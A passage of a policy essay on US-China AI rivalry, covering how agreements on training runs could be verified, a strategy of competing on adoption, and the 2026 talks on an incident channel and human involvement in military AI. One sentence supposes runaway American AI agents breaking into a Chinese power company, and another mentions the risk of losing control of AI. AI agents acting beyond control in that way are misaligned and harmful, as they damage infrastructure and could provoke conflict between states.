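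Inspectors could also learn secrets. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring strict enough to catch cheating often reveals enough to help the other side in a war. Rivals have sometimes avoided this problem by checking only one thing. After the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk for 13 years, and Soviet inspectors lived beside an American one in Utah. They checked what left the plants without getting the designs. Chip fingerprints could work similarly if inspectors reran the training on a sealed machine that both governments trusted, but nobody has shown this on a frontier training run.

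The claim that nobody could verify an agreement is too strong for very large training runs on known chips, but much closer to the truth for research and small hidden sites. AI may eventually solve part of this problem. Rendall and colleagues think it could help monitor arms control.

### Competing on adoption

The United States could instead try to win the part of the contest that doesn't need AGI. It would train more people to use AI, help ordinary companies and government offices adopt it, and sell it to other countries. Ding's work on the spread of technology provides the best argument for this policy. If a country's models are 10% less useful than its rival's but its companies use them twice as widely, it gets 80% more out of them. The policy also needs no agreement with China and no inspectors.

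People who expect AGI soon reply that adopting today's models would matter little once a rival had machines that could do most of the work by themselves. Ding would not accept this objection, because it assumes that AGI will arrive quickly and be decisive. It is harder for him to answer the objection that American laboratories are racing each other for customers as well as racing China, and would keep building more capable models whatever the government emphasised. Adoption may be the best way to compete with China, but it does nothing to reduce the risk of losing control of AI, and it might increase that risk by connecting more of the economy to the same few models.

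### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments are discussing AI but have so far agreed to very little that would need verifying. Biden administration officials met Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss its risks. In September 2026 the two countries held their first dialogue on AI within their regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it in New York (华尔街见闻's *中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* names both).

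At the Washington summit later that month, Trump and Xi formalized the dialogue, promised another round in November and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI". CBS News reported that the leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

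An incident channel could be useful even between governments that distrust each other. If runaway American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake it for an NSA attack, and a quick warning could prevent retaliation. But the sender would have to admit an embarrassing failure to its main rival, possibly before it knew what had happened. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would count. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that in mid-November the two governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

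Within a week of the summit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). But his administration did not drop the dialogue. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

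Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for cooperation on safety and said that AI must always remain under human control (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)). The main result on AI was an understanding about its military use. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). It is unclear whether officials held the separate round of the dialogue promised for November.

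The understanding is broader but vaguer than the one Joe Biden reached with Xi in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A person who approves a hundred targets an hour on a computer's advice counts as "involved", and neither government could easily check whether the other had even that much supervision. Bessent was clear that the understanding would not slow the competition. In the same interview he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because that was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. That week his government tightened the rules on renting chips abroad.

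Bessent's position is close to competing without sprinting, at least in how it treats China. He wants to keep the American lead, restrict China's access to chips, and talk with China about accidents. His position doesn't include any limit on American laboratories, which Amodei and Altman are now asking for. Trump and Xi were due to meet once more in 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where tariffs were likely to take up much of the agenda.
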